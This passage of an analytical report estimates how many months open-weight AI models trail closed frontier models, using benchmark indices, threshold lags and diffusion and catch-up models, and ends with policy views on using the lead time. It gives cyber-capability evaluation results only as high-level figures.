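No single test works for both old and new models. Early models fail nearly every question on a hard test, and recent ones answer nearly every question on an easy test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it uses item response theory, which was developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In its simplest form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

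expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* · (*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability needed to score 50%), and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. Fitting this formula to all the available results at once gives every model a value of *C*, which is its index score, even when models were never tested on the same benchmark.

For its estimate of May 2026, Epoch AI took each day from 1 January to 28 May and did the following:

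1. Find the open-weight model with the highest index score so far.
2. Go back to the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than this one.
3. Count the days since then.

The average lag was four months, but this depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an index score of 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November. By these scores, the frontier had been above K2.6's level for at least five months. But the scores are uncertain, and K2.6's could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. Epoch AI therefore recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the frontier model in at least 5% of them. If the open model's index score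 has to be strictly higher instead, the average lag is six months.

The lenient rule makes it easier for an open model to count as having caught up when it has fewer test results, because its score is then less certain. A rough check also supports the longer figure. The best open models were on average 8 points below the best closed ones, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take 8/14 of a year, or just under seven months, so four months is a low estimate.

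In October 2025 Epoch AI reported an average lag of 3.5 months since the start of 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the later four-month estimate as a slight widening. But four months is well inside the earlier interval, and the earlier calculation averaged over capability levels instead of days, so the difference is poor evidence of a trend.

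### A stopwatch for every score

The threshold method needs no common scale. For each benchmark, the analyst sets a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each score is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. For the scores that both o1-preview and R1 crossed on release, the lag is 130 days, or 4.3 months. The analyst assigns that lag to January 2025, when R1, the open model, was released.

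Researchers who did this for 17 benchmarks in 2026 collected about 110 such intervals. They left out any threshold that an untested model would probably have crossed sooner. The best open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available. The public result matches the four to six months from Epoch AI's index, which makes it less likely that either method is badly wrong. The choice of tests therefore matters more than the choice between these two methods.

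The intervals measure how long gaps lasted, which can differ from how far behind a particular model was. A strong new open model may cross several thresholds on the same day, ending intervals that began at different times. One of the intervals for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, was about ten months, although K2.5's score matched that of a closed model released after that interval began.

### Public tests, private tests and long tasks

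Developers can train on a public test's questions, or on close imitations of them, and so raise their models' scores by more than the models' general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) allows a direct comparison between a public and a private test in software engineering. The public test, SWE-bench Verified, is a set of real programming problems. The private one, PortBench, was written by CAISI and requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language.

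| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public), % | PortBench (private), % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 73.6 | 43.8 |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one, PortBench. Its developer, Z.ai, had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in ability, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 at this kind of work. Training towards benchmarks is a likely reason for the wider gap on PortBench. However, Opus 4.8 also scored much lower there, so the test may be harder or require skills that fewer developers have worked on.

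In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) assumes that the leading Chinese laboratories concentrate slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones, but calls it naive to think that this explains their position. In his account, the richest laboratories pay very high prices for new training tasks, and followers buy them later at a steep discount. Followers can then keep up wherever someone can build training tasks that resemble the test. He expects them to struggle more in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where the data are less public.

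This helps explain the very short lags on Artificial Analysis's index. scaling01 points out that tests of agents and short programming problems, the areas developers are working on hardest, make up 58% of the index. The index also doesn't account for how difficult each test is.

The measured lag also depends on the length of the task. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on longer simulated attacks. One is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found longer lags on the simulated attacks than on the short tasks, but AISI has fewer simulations and treats their results as weaker evidence. AISI also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks knowledge of cybersecurity or the ability to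 carry out a long plan.

The table shows these results alongside the others for the same models. The broad measure is CAISI's for the first two models. For Kimi K3, it is Epoch AI's index, as calculated by scaling01.

| Lag in months | Artificial Analysis index | Broad measure | Short cyber tasks | Long simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 | 8 | 5 | more than 7 |
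| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 | 6 | 4 | just under 7 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.2–1.6 | 4.4–5.3 | not given | not given |

K3 can be compared with other models in steps instead of months. TechInformed reports that in joint British and American tests, K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, versus step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models.

Later measurements fall in the same range. In September, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at understanding photographs of half-assembled furniture, a task that few developers are likely to have trained for. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, gives the lag in its title for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, using a version of Epoch AI's index built from cybersecurity tests. In the most recent estimate, from 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026)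 puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag of "open models" usually means the lag of the best one, and another well-funded developer's model may be nearly twice as far behind.

### Errors in both directions

Some errors make open models look further behind than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run an open model through another company rather than the developer's own service, and that company's copy may have faults that lower the model's scores. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. It still found a lag of six months, so poor hosting can't be the main reason for the longer estimates.

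Missing evaluations can also make the gap look larger. If nobody tests the first open model to cross a threshold, the gap is measured to a later model that somebody did test. When Epoch AI published its estimate in October 2025, it had too few results to score two recent open models, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, and warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was. Unequal access to private tests could add to the measured gap too. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, and any advantage from this would make closed models cross its thresholds earlier.

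The most important error in the other direction comes from models that their developers haven't released. A lag calculated from release dates leaves out the time a finished model spends inside the company. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released the related model Fable 5 to the public. The correction is simple:

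lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If a follower releases its model four months after the leader, but the leader held its model for 114 days before release and the follower held its own for one month, the follower finished 6.7 months after the leader. Outsiders seldom know how long followers hold their models, though. scaling01 guesses that the American laboratories' longer safety testing could add about a month to the lag. Long delays before release aren't new, as GPT-4 shows, so they distort the size of the measured lag more than its trend.

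Corrections of this kind don't help with models that a company never releases, because outsiders have no public scores to place them on an index. If leading laboratories start keeping their best models for their own use, the measured lag could shrink while the real lag grows.

### Why a past lag does not predict the next one

All of these lags measure the time since the leader passed the follower's present level, so the leader's later progress doesn't affect them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 estimated its score on Epoch AI's index at about 161. Three months later, Kimi K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5, between the scores of two OpenAI models from February and March, so its lag was about five months. That lag would have been the same if Mythos Preview had scored 200 or had never existed.

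The forward-looking gap is the time from a leader's release until a follower reaches the same level. For new models it's a forecast, because the follower hasn't arrived yet. If the two developers improve steadily, the difference between the calculations is easy to see. Let *G* be the gap in points, *v*(leader) the leader's progress in points per year, and *v*(follower) the follower's:

backward-looking lag = *G* / *v*(leader)

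catch-up time = *G* / *v*(follower)

A follower's catch-up time equals its backward-looking lag only if both developers move at the same speed. In practice, progress also comes in jumps. When a leader makes one, the catch-up time grows immediately, but the backward-looking lag doesn't change.

scaling01 extended the trends of individual developers and of Chinese models as a group to estimate when they would reach Mythos Preview's level:

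| Trend used | Date of reaching Mythos Preview's level | Months after Mythos Preview (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 (7.1–10.6) |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 (6.6–12.5) |
| All leading Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 11 (8.7–14.4) |

The same data give a lag of about five months looking back and nine to eleven months looking forward. The ranges cover only the uncertainty in the trend lines, not a possible breakthrough by a follower or an error in Mythos Preview's estimated score.

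AISI similarly warns that the lag it found, four to seven months, describes how quickly open models matched closed ones released up to February 2026. It does not predict whether open models will match the much larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI's ExploitBench results illustrate the size of those jumps, with GLM-5.2 scoring 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

One cyber capability reached an open model sooner than scaling01's trends suggested. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could, and put the gap at about five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the report also cites CAISI, which had examined GLM-5.3 separately. The comparison covers only one kind of cyber ability, and GLM-5.3 could have that ability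 without being as good at it as Mythos Preview. Defenders may care most about when any downloadable model can first build such attacks, which can be well before an open model matches the leader's overall score.

Another reason for caution is that the threshold method counts a gap only once an open model closes it. The average can therefore look short when several long gaps are still open. For example, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath when Moonshot announced it, so that gap will last longer than seven months.

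The gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays constant. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi guessed that K3 was about six months behind and wrote that "the months are denser now". By Epoch AI's figures, six months of progress is 7 points at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year, but only 3 points at the rate for models that don't reason before answering, which is 6 points a year.

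### The lag of small developers

Well-funded companies built all the models discussed so far in this section. What these lags mean for a small developer depends on what it wants to do with a model.

A small developer willing to rent computers can use the best open model as soon as somebody publishes the weights, so its lag is the same as that model's. The cost is modest. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

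Running a model on one's own hardware takes longer. In August 2025 Epoch AI studied models that fit on a single top-of-the-range gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500. Such a card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 29.8 gibibytes of memory. With each parameter compressed to about half a byte, a model with 40 billion parameters takes up about 20 of them. Another 6.6 hold the text the model is working on, and about 2 go to other software. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best models of this size and another to the frontier, and measured the average distance between them in months:

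| Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (people choose between two anonymous answers) | 12.4 |

The lag was longest on LM Arena, where people judge the answers. This fits Epoch AI's warning that small models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks. But the small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year while the frontier gained 80.

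Epoch AI had not published an update by the end of October 2026, and the estimate may no longer hold. It allows for only 8,000 tokens of working text, but by 2025 some reasoning models wrote 20,000 tokens per answer. Those tokens would take up about 15 gibibytes, leaving room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters unless the developer used techniques to save memory. Agents that work for hours need even more memory. The best open models have also grown far beyond this limit. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill the memory of nearly 50 such cards even at half a byte each. A small developer can download K3 the same day as everyone else, but the best model it can run at home may be much weaker.

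The study also measured what small developers can run rather than what they can build, because large organisations such as Alibaba, Google and LG made most of the models in it. A developer that had to train a comparable model from scratch would be further behind, by years if its budget were a thousandth of the leader's.

### Constant, cyclical or widening?

Measures of the lag have moved in different directions. Using Artificial Analysis's index, yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. The threshold study, by contrast, found that the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. In cybersecurity, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 and 4 to 7 months for those it tested in 2026. The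 lag on Epoch AI's general index has no clear trend.

Part of the conflict comes from the tests. Artificial Analysis's current index consists of tasks that are hard for today's models, and yaroslavvb warns that its ranking of the earliest models, which score close to zero, is unreliable. The starting date matters too. DeepSeek-V3 had a long lag and R1, a month later, had a short one, so an analyst will find a narrowing gap when starting from V3 and a widening gap when starting from R1.

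Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading laboratory develops a new type of model and closing as other developers work out how it did so. They identify three eras, each with its own set of benchmarks: early scaling from 2022, reasoning from September 2024, and agents from 2025. In the reasoning era, an updated version of R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. The threshold method gives about half that, 4.3 months, because the original R1 had passed o1-preview on some tests but was still 12 points short on their combined score. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

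The paper concludes that the closing time halves with every era. Three eras are too few to establish this, and the result depends on which model is used as the starting point of the third era. If it is GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 in the paper's own tests, the closing time fell by less than a third.

The cycle itself has better support. On the index Epoch AI used in October 2025, Meta's open Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model in mid-2024, and then OpenAI's first reasoning models opened a new gap. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a smaller example. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on a test of long cyberattacks. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and K3 did so that summer.

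Under the second view of what drives the spread, the lag should stay constant if the leaders' spending stays a fixed multiple of the followers' and costs fall at a steady rate. It should widen if the leaders' spending grows faster than the followers'. Under the third view, a follower on a fixed budget should fall further behind in months while the difference in scores shrinks. On Epoch AI's index, which has no upper limit, that difference was about 7 points in the first study and 8 in the second. This counts only slightly against the third view, because the follower companies don't have fixed budgets and the uncertainty is large.

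A narrowing lag would fit the first view, since more developers would be searching and copying one another. But richer followers or more training towards the tests would also narrow the lag, and none of these studies compares it with the number of developers. The cycle fits a mixture of the first two views, in which laboratories with a lot of compute open the gaps and widespread copying closes them. Cloutier and colleagues chose the starting points of their eras from closed models, so the eras can't be used to settle whether this mixture is right. A better test would be whether followers ever start an era.

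The evidence fits a cycle, with lags mostly between four and eight months, better than a steady rise or fall, so the measured lag depends on the date of measurement. In January 2025, just after R1's release, followers looked closer to the leaders than they have at most times since. Anyone who projected that lag forward would have expected later breakthroughs to spread sooner than they did.

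## From a lag to a forecast: first arrival, typical arrival and catch-up

The measured lags describe followers that have already matched a leader's capability. When a leading laboratory has just shown a new capability, a forecaster wants to know when the first follower will have it, when a typical follower will, and how long a follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. The answers can differ by years because they depend on different inputs.

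### Base rates from corn, factories and consumer goods

Economists have measured how technologies spread since the 1950s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how quickly American farmers took up hybrid seed, and fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each state and farming district:

share using hybrid seed = *K* / (1 + exp(−*b* · (*t* − *m*)))

Here *K* is the share at which the curve levels off, *b* is how fast it rises and *m* is the date of its midpoint. Areas differed in when the spread began, how fast it went and the share at which it stopped. Griliches (1960) later reported that the S-shape appeared almost everywhere, with the fastest growth near the midpoint, and that farm machines such as combines and balers followed the same pattern.

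For small AI developers, the starting date may be the hardest of these to forecast, because they often can't begin until somebody publishes a suitable open model. Similarly, farmers couldn't plant a hybrid until somebody had bred one that suited their area.

In 1961 Edwin Mansfield tested a simple model of how firms imitate each other on twelve innovations in four industries, and it fitted the data quite well. In 1985 he used data from 100 American firms to measure how fast industrial secrets leak. On average, rivals learned of a decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. These figures are the closest we have to a base rate for how fast a laboratory's unpublished methods leak. But they measure when rivals had the information, so a forecaster has to add the time it takes to build a working copy.

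AI followers have sometimes needed less time than that to produce a comparable system. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after o1-preview, and the academic team behind RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 within seven months. Software is likely to spread faster than factory methods because nobody has to install machinery to use a downloaded model, and rivals can start testing a new commercial model on the day it goes on sale. However, people remember these two cases partly because the copies came quickly. A laboratory can also keep its best model to itself, and a rival that knows the method may still lack the chips to use it.

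Many forecasts of new products use a model from Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). It assumes that the more people have already bought a product, the more likely the rest are to buy it. Van den Bulte and Joshi (2005), in *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators*, give the model in this form:

chance of adopting per unit of time, for those who have not yet done so = *p* + *q* · *F*

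*F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, *p* is the tendency to adopt without copying anyone, and *q* is the strength of imitation. If *p* is zero, the model reduces to a logistic curve like the one Griliches used.

All these curves describe adoption, and a household can buy a television without being able to make one. Applying the Bass model to the spread of capability is therefore an analogy, and rates estimated from household goods shouldn't be carried over to AI developers.

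### Three hundred developers

Suppose a laboratory demonstrates a new capability and 300 small developers try to reproduce it. The rates below are assumptions, used only to illustrate the calculation. Each developer independently has a 1% chance of success per month.

Together the developers succeed at a rate of 300 × 0.01 = 3 a month, so the first success comes after a third of a month on average, or about ten days. A typical developer waits much longer. After *t* months the share that has succeeded is 1 − e^(−0.01*t*), which reaches one half after ln 2 / 0.01 ≈ 69 months.

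Now let the developers imitate one another, with *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.3 a month. Once half have succeeded, each of the others has a monthly rate of 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.16, sixteen times what it was at the start. Solving the Bass equation for the time at which a share *F* has succeeded gives

*t* = ln[(1 + (*q*/*p*) · *F*) / (1 − *F*)] / (*p* + *q*)

For *F* = 0.5 this is ln 32 / 0.31, or about 11 months. Imitation cuts the typical wait by more than four-fifths but hardly changes the time of the first arrival, because developers have nobody to imitate until one of them succeeds.

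The last step is a fixed delay. Suppose a developer who has worked out what to do still needs three months to train the model, and others can copy only finished models.

| Months until | First success (average) | 10% have succeeded | Half have succeeded | 90% have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 0.3 | 10.5 | 69 | 230 |
| With imitation | 0.3 | 4.8 | 11 | 18 |
| With imitation and three months' training | 3.3 | 10.5 | 20 | 29 |

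The training delay adds three months to the first arrival but about nine to the typical one. Each imitator has to wait for a finished model before spending three months training its own, so the delays add up as developers copy one another. Shortening each training run would therefore bring the typical arrival forward more than the first. Fine-tuning an existing model may take only days, and in that case the second row is the better guide.

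More developers can't shorten the training delay. The average time to first arrival is

*D* + 1 / (*N* · *p*)

where *D* is the delay and *N* is the number of developers. Going from 300 developers to 3,000 brings the first arrival forward from 3.3 months to 3.0, a gain of nine days. The typical arrival doesn't change at all, since in the Bass model imitation depends on the share of developers who have succeeded and not on how many there are.

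*Innovation and Imitation* (Benhabib, Brunet and Hager, 2020) presents a related model in which firms can keep improving after they have copied. In each period, each firm may move up one step in productivity, and a newcomer may copy it. The least productive firms then drop out, which keeps the number of firms, *N*, constant. The frontier moves faster with more firms, but its speed approaches an upper limit very slowly. The shortfall from that limit is inversely proportional to the square of log *N*, so going from 100 firms to 10,000 cuts it to about a quarter. The distance between the best firm and the worst grows in proportion to log *N*, so the same increase roughly doubles it.

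In that model, the gap between first and typical arrival grows with the number of firms. Occasionally one firm also gets so far ahead that a sizeable share of the industry copies it, directly or through its imitators. Benhabib and colleagues warn that their formulas may be inaccurate even for 10,000 firms, so for 300 developers only the direction of these effects is useful.

### One release can replace hundreds of copies

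The Bass model leaves out published weights, the most important shortcut for small developers. If one successful developer publishes its weights, the other 299 no longer have to reproduce the capability.

Suppose one successful developer in 50 publishes. The chance that nobody has published after *n* successes is 0.98^*n*, which falls to one half at about 34 successes. With imitation, the 34th success comes after about five months if there is no training delay, or about 11 months with the three-month delay. A typical developer would then have the capability a few days later, compared with 11 or 20 months in the table. If one in ten published, seven successes would give an even chance that someone had published, and without the delay that would take less than two months.

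Past technical progress is a better guide to whether a developer can copy a capability than to whether it will publish the result. A company may publish every model for two years and then change its policy. A forecaster should estimate the chance of publication separately for each developer that is likely to arrive early, because a few of them usually account for most of the total chance.

Developers also differ in ability. Van den Bulte and Joshi split the population into "influentials", who may act on their own or copy one another, and imitators, who only copy. Influentials can affect imitators, but not the other way round. Across 33 data sets, their model fitted better overall than the standard Bass model. It also allows adoption to slow after most influentials have adopted and speed up again when imitators follow.

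Well-funded laboratories and small developers resemble these two groups, although small developers sometimes influence laboratories. If several large laboratories reproduce a capability within months and the spread then seems to stop, it may resume once someone publishes a model that small developers can use. A forecaster who has fitted a single curve might instead conclude that the spread has ended.

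### Which assumptions matter most

For the first arrival, the most important inputs are the success rate of developers working alone and the fixed delay. For the typical arrival, imitation matters more. Starting from the version with imitation and no delay:

| Change | First arrival, months | Half have succeeded, months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 11.2 |
| Half as many developers | 0.67 | 11.2 |
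| Half the rate of success alone | 0.67 | 13.5 |
| Half the strength of imitation | 0.33 | 17.7 |

The success rate of developers working alone is also the hardest input to estimate. It is hard to tell a developer with a 1% monthly chance of success from one with a 0.01% chance, since both will nearly always fail in any given month. But 300 developers with a 0.01% chance would need 33 months on average to produce a first success.

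Early data don't show how strongly developers imitate one another either. After three months, about 14 developers should have succeeded if they imitate one another and about nine if they don't, a difference that chance could easily produce. Yet the typical arrival comes after 11 months with imitation and after nearly six years without it. By month six the expected numbers are 45 and 17, so the forecaster can tell the cases apart, but a defender may already have lost half the time available.

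Assuming independence causes a larger error, because developers who share base models and methods tend to fail together. In an extreme case, the 300 developers might form ten groups whose members always succeed or fail at the same time. The combined rate would then be 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a month, and the average wait for the first success would rise from ten days to ten months.

Uncertainty that all the developers share has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods can produce the capability. If they can, each developer has a 2% chance of succeeding each month; otherwise none can succeed. Each developer's overall chance in the first month is still 1%. If 300 developers each had an independent 1% chance a month, the probability that none succeeded within three months would be about one in 8,000. With the shared uncertainty, it is about one half.

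A forecaster should therefore estimate whether the approach can work before multiplying by the number of developers. In the second case, three months without a success would be strong evidence that current methods don't work. It would be much weaker evidence about what happens after a new open model or technique appears, because either could put the capability within everyone's reach at once.

### If the leader stopped

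Catch-up time needs a different model, because a leader that stops also stops producing things for followers to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a leading country and a follower. The follower's progress has two sources:

follower's speed = *a* + *δ* · *G*

*G* is the gap in capability, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* (delta) is the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month. This learning includes copying methods as well as distillation. It's fastest when the follower is far behind and has a lot to copy.

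When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + *δ* · *G*)

If *a* stays constant and the gap starts at *G*₀, the solution is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*) · e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*

The follower catches up at the time *T* when the gap reaches zero. Setting *G*(*T*) = 0 and rearranging gives e^(*δT*) = 1 + *δG*₀/*a*, and therefore

*T* = (1/*δ*) · ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*)

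To see what this implies, measure capability in months of progress at the leader's old speed. A follower that is six months behind and keeping pace has a gap of 6 and a speed of 1. Suppose that it owes 0.2 of that speed to its own research and 0.8 to the leader, so *δ* is 0.8/6, or about 0.133. After the leader halts, its progress looks like this:

| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Follower's speed |
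|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months but needs another six to close the rest, because by then there is little left to copy. Dividing the gap by the follower's present speed would have given six months, but that calculation works only if the follower can maintain its speed without copying.

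If the leader had kept improving, the follower would have reached the leader's present level in six months, because it would still have had plenty to learn from. So a forecast of when followers will match today's best model depends on what the leader does next, even though today's best model won't change.

A leader could also slow down without stopping. Gan shows that if the leader then moves at a constant speed *v*, the gap tends towards (*v* − *a*)/*δ*. In the example, a leader that halved its speed would stay ahead, but its lead would shrink from 6 towards about 2.3. The follower could overtake only if the leader's speed fell below *a*, the follower's speed from its own research.

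### Where the 12 months come from

Gan's full model covers a future period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's research speeds up over time because its computing power doubles every six months, which doubles its research capacity every year, and because more capable models make its research more productive. With Gan's fitted values, the constant-speed formula gives a catch-up time of about 15 months. Allowing for this acceleration shortens it to 12 months.

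But the 12-month catch-up time is an input to Gan's model. Gan chose *a* and *δ* to make the model reproduce it and a six-month lag, taking both figures from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In August 2026, that forecasting group judged that the United States led China by about four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. It reasoned that much of China's progress came from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States.

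In the model, the two judgments can both be true only if the follower gets enough of its progress from the leader. In the full version, the required share is 81% of the follower's initial progress. In the constant-speed version, it is 94% for a four-month lag, 80% for six months and 58% for eight. Nobody has measured this share directly.

People who doubt that distillation explains most of China's progress may find 81% too high, although the figure also covers ideas that Chinese researchers learn from papers, products and former employees of American companies. Gan calculates how the answer changes if the follower does more of its own research. The lag is six months in every row:

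| Source of the follower's initial progress | Catch-up time, months |
|---|---|
| 81% from the leader | 12.0 |
| 61% from the leader | 9.1 |
| 41% from the leader | 7.6 |
| All from its own research | 6.0 |
| All from its own research, with computing power equal to the leader's | 4.4 |

A six-month lag is therefore consistent with catch-up times from about four months to a year. Better measurements of the lag wouldn't narrow this range much. Evidence about how followers progress when they lose access to a leader's models would help more, because it would show how much followers depend on those models.

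In Gan's full model, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the rate of learning from the leader raises it to 14.9. These effects are modest because each change slows only one of the follower's two sources of progress.

Catch-up time can also fall while the capability gap measured by benchmarks stays the same. If both countries froze their capabilities but kept installing chips, a follower that resumed work after one year would need 8.6 months to reach the frozen frontier, and one that resumed after two years would need 5.7 months.

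Gan's calculations are for two countries and don't transfer directly to hundreds of small developers, but the simple formula suggests how much such developers depend on others. One that is six months behind, keeps pace with the leader and gets 98% of its progress from others would need about two years to catch up if everyone else stopped. If American releases ended, small developers could still learn from one another and from the best-funded follower, so they might slow down much less than in this example.

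### Testing forecasts on past cases

The Bass model has a reasonable record with consumer goods. When Bass applied it to historical data on eleven products, it predicted the size and timing of peak sales well. According to *Diffusion of New Products*, the same pattern has since recurred across many products and countries. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance* describes a stricter test, predicting the next period's sales from earlier ones. On eight products, a method that also estimates the uncertainty in *p* and *q* made better predictions than ordinary curve fitting.

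A good fit doesn't prove that people were imitating each other. Van den Bulte and Joshi note that the cause of a curve can rarely be identified from total sales, since different processes can produce similar curves. Predicting the next period is also easier than the task in AI, where a forecaster has to predict a date before the first follower has arrived.

A fair test would start with a list of capabilities chosen when a leader first demonstrated them, including any that nobody has copied yet. For each, the forecaster would give the probability of a match within, say, six months, using only what people knew at the time. The usual score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

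Two crude rules show how this works. One takes Mansfield's year as the average wait for a copy and assumes a constant monthly chance, which gives 1 − e^(−6/12) = 39% within six months. The other uses Epoch AI's average lag of four months and gives 78%. Four cases provide the outcomes:

| Leader's result | Matched within six months? | Score, one-year rule | Score, four-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
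| o1-preview on the AIME | Yes, by R1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Mythos Preview building complete cyberattacks | Yes, by GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| AlphaFold 2's accuracy | No | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath | No | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Average | | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Both rules do worse than always answering 50%. Four cases picked with hindsight can't show which rule is better, and the second rule uses a lag that nobody had measured when DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2. The results also depend heavily on the choice of cases, since the four-month rule looks excellent on the first two alone.

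A serious test would need dozens of separate cases. The threshold study has about 110 intervals, but they are not all separate, because one release can cross several thresholds. A forecaster who correctly predicted R1's release would be right about every threshold R1 crossed, but would have made only one successful prediction. Tests should therefore group benchmark scores by release, since the sample size is closer to the number of releases than to the number of scores.

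## What to do with the lead time: three answers

Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software, because of the model's hacking abilities. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues, and had about a five-month head start on anyone who had to wait for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

Some people want defenders to use the lead time to prepare. Others want governments to lengthen it by limiting who gets such models. Still others would rather build defences that work however long it lasts.

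### Use it to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when that capability is widely available.

Toner starts from the premise that any fixed capability gets cheaper over time. A government can follow the most advanced systems by watching the few companies able to pay for them, but to keep one particular ability away from terrorists, such as help with engineering smallpox, it has to watch more people every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect because ordinary soil contains a little. Permanent control would become steadily more invasive and less effective, so she would focus on preparing before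 the capability spreads.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, work out where preparation can help. They describe a chain in which somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it harmfully, the use does some initial damage, and that damage has wider effects. Restrictions on models act on the first two steps. Adaptation leaves those alone and acts on the other three. Against cyberattacks on a power grid, for example, it could include:

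| Kind of measure | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Fewer people attempt an attack | Agreements to prosecute attackers abroad, better detection of intruders |
| Defence | Fewer attempts succeed | AI tools that find and patch weaknesses, networks for sharing warnings |
| Remedy | Successful attacks do less damage | Backup power for hospitals, rehearsed plans for restarting the grid |

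Many useful measures don't involve AI. Toner's suggestions for countering biological threats include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work against many viruses.

### Who needs to know what

The people who first learn about a dangerous capability are rarely the ones who have to prepare for it. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish four points at which information becomes available:

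| When | What people can learn | Who is likely to have it first |
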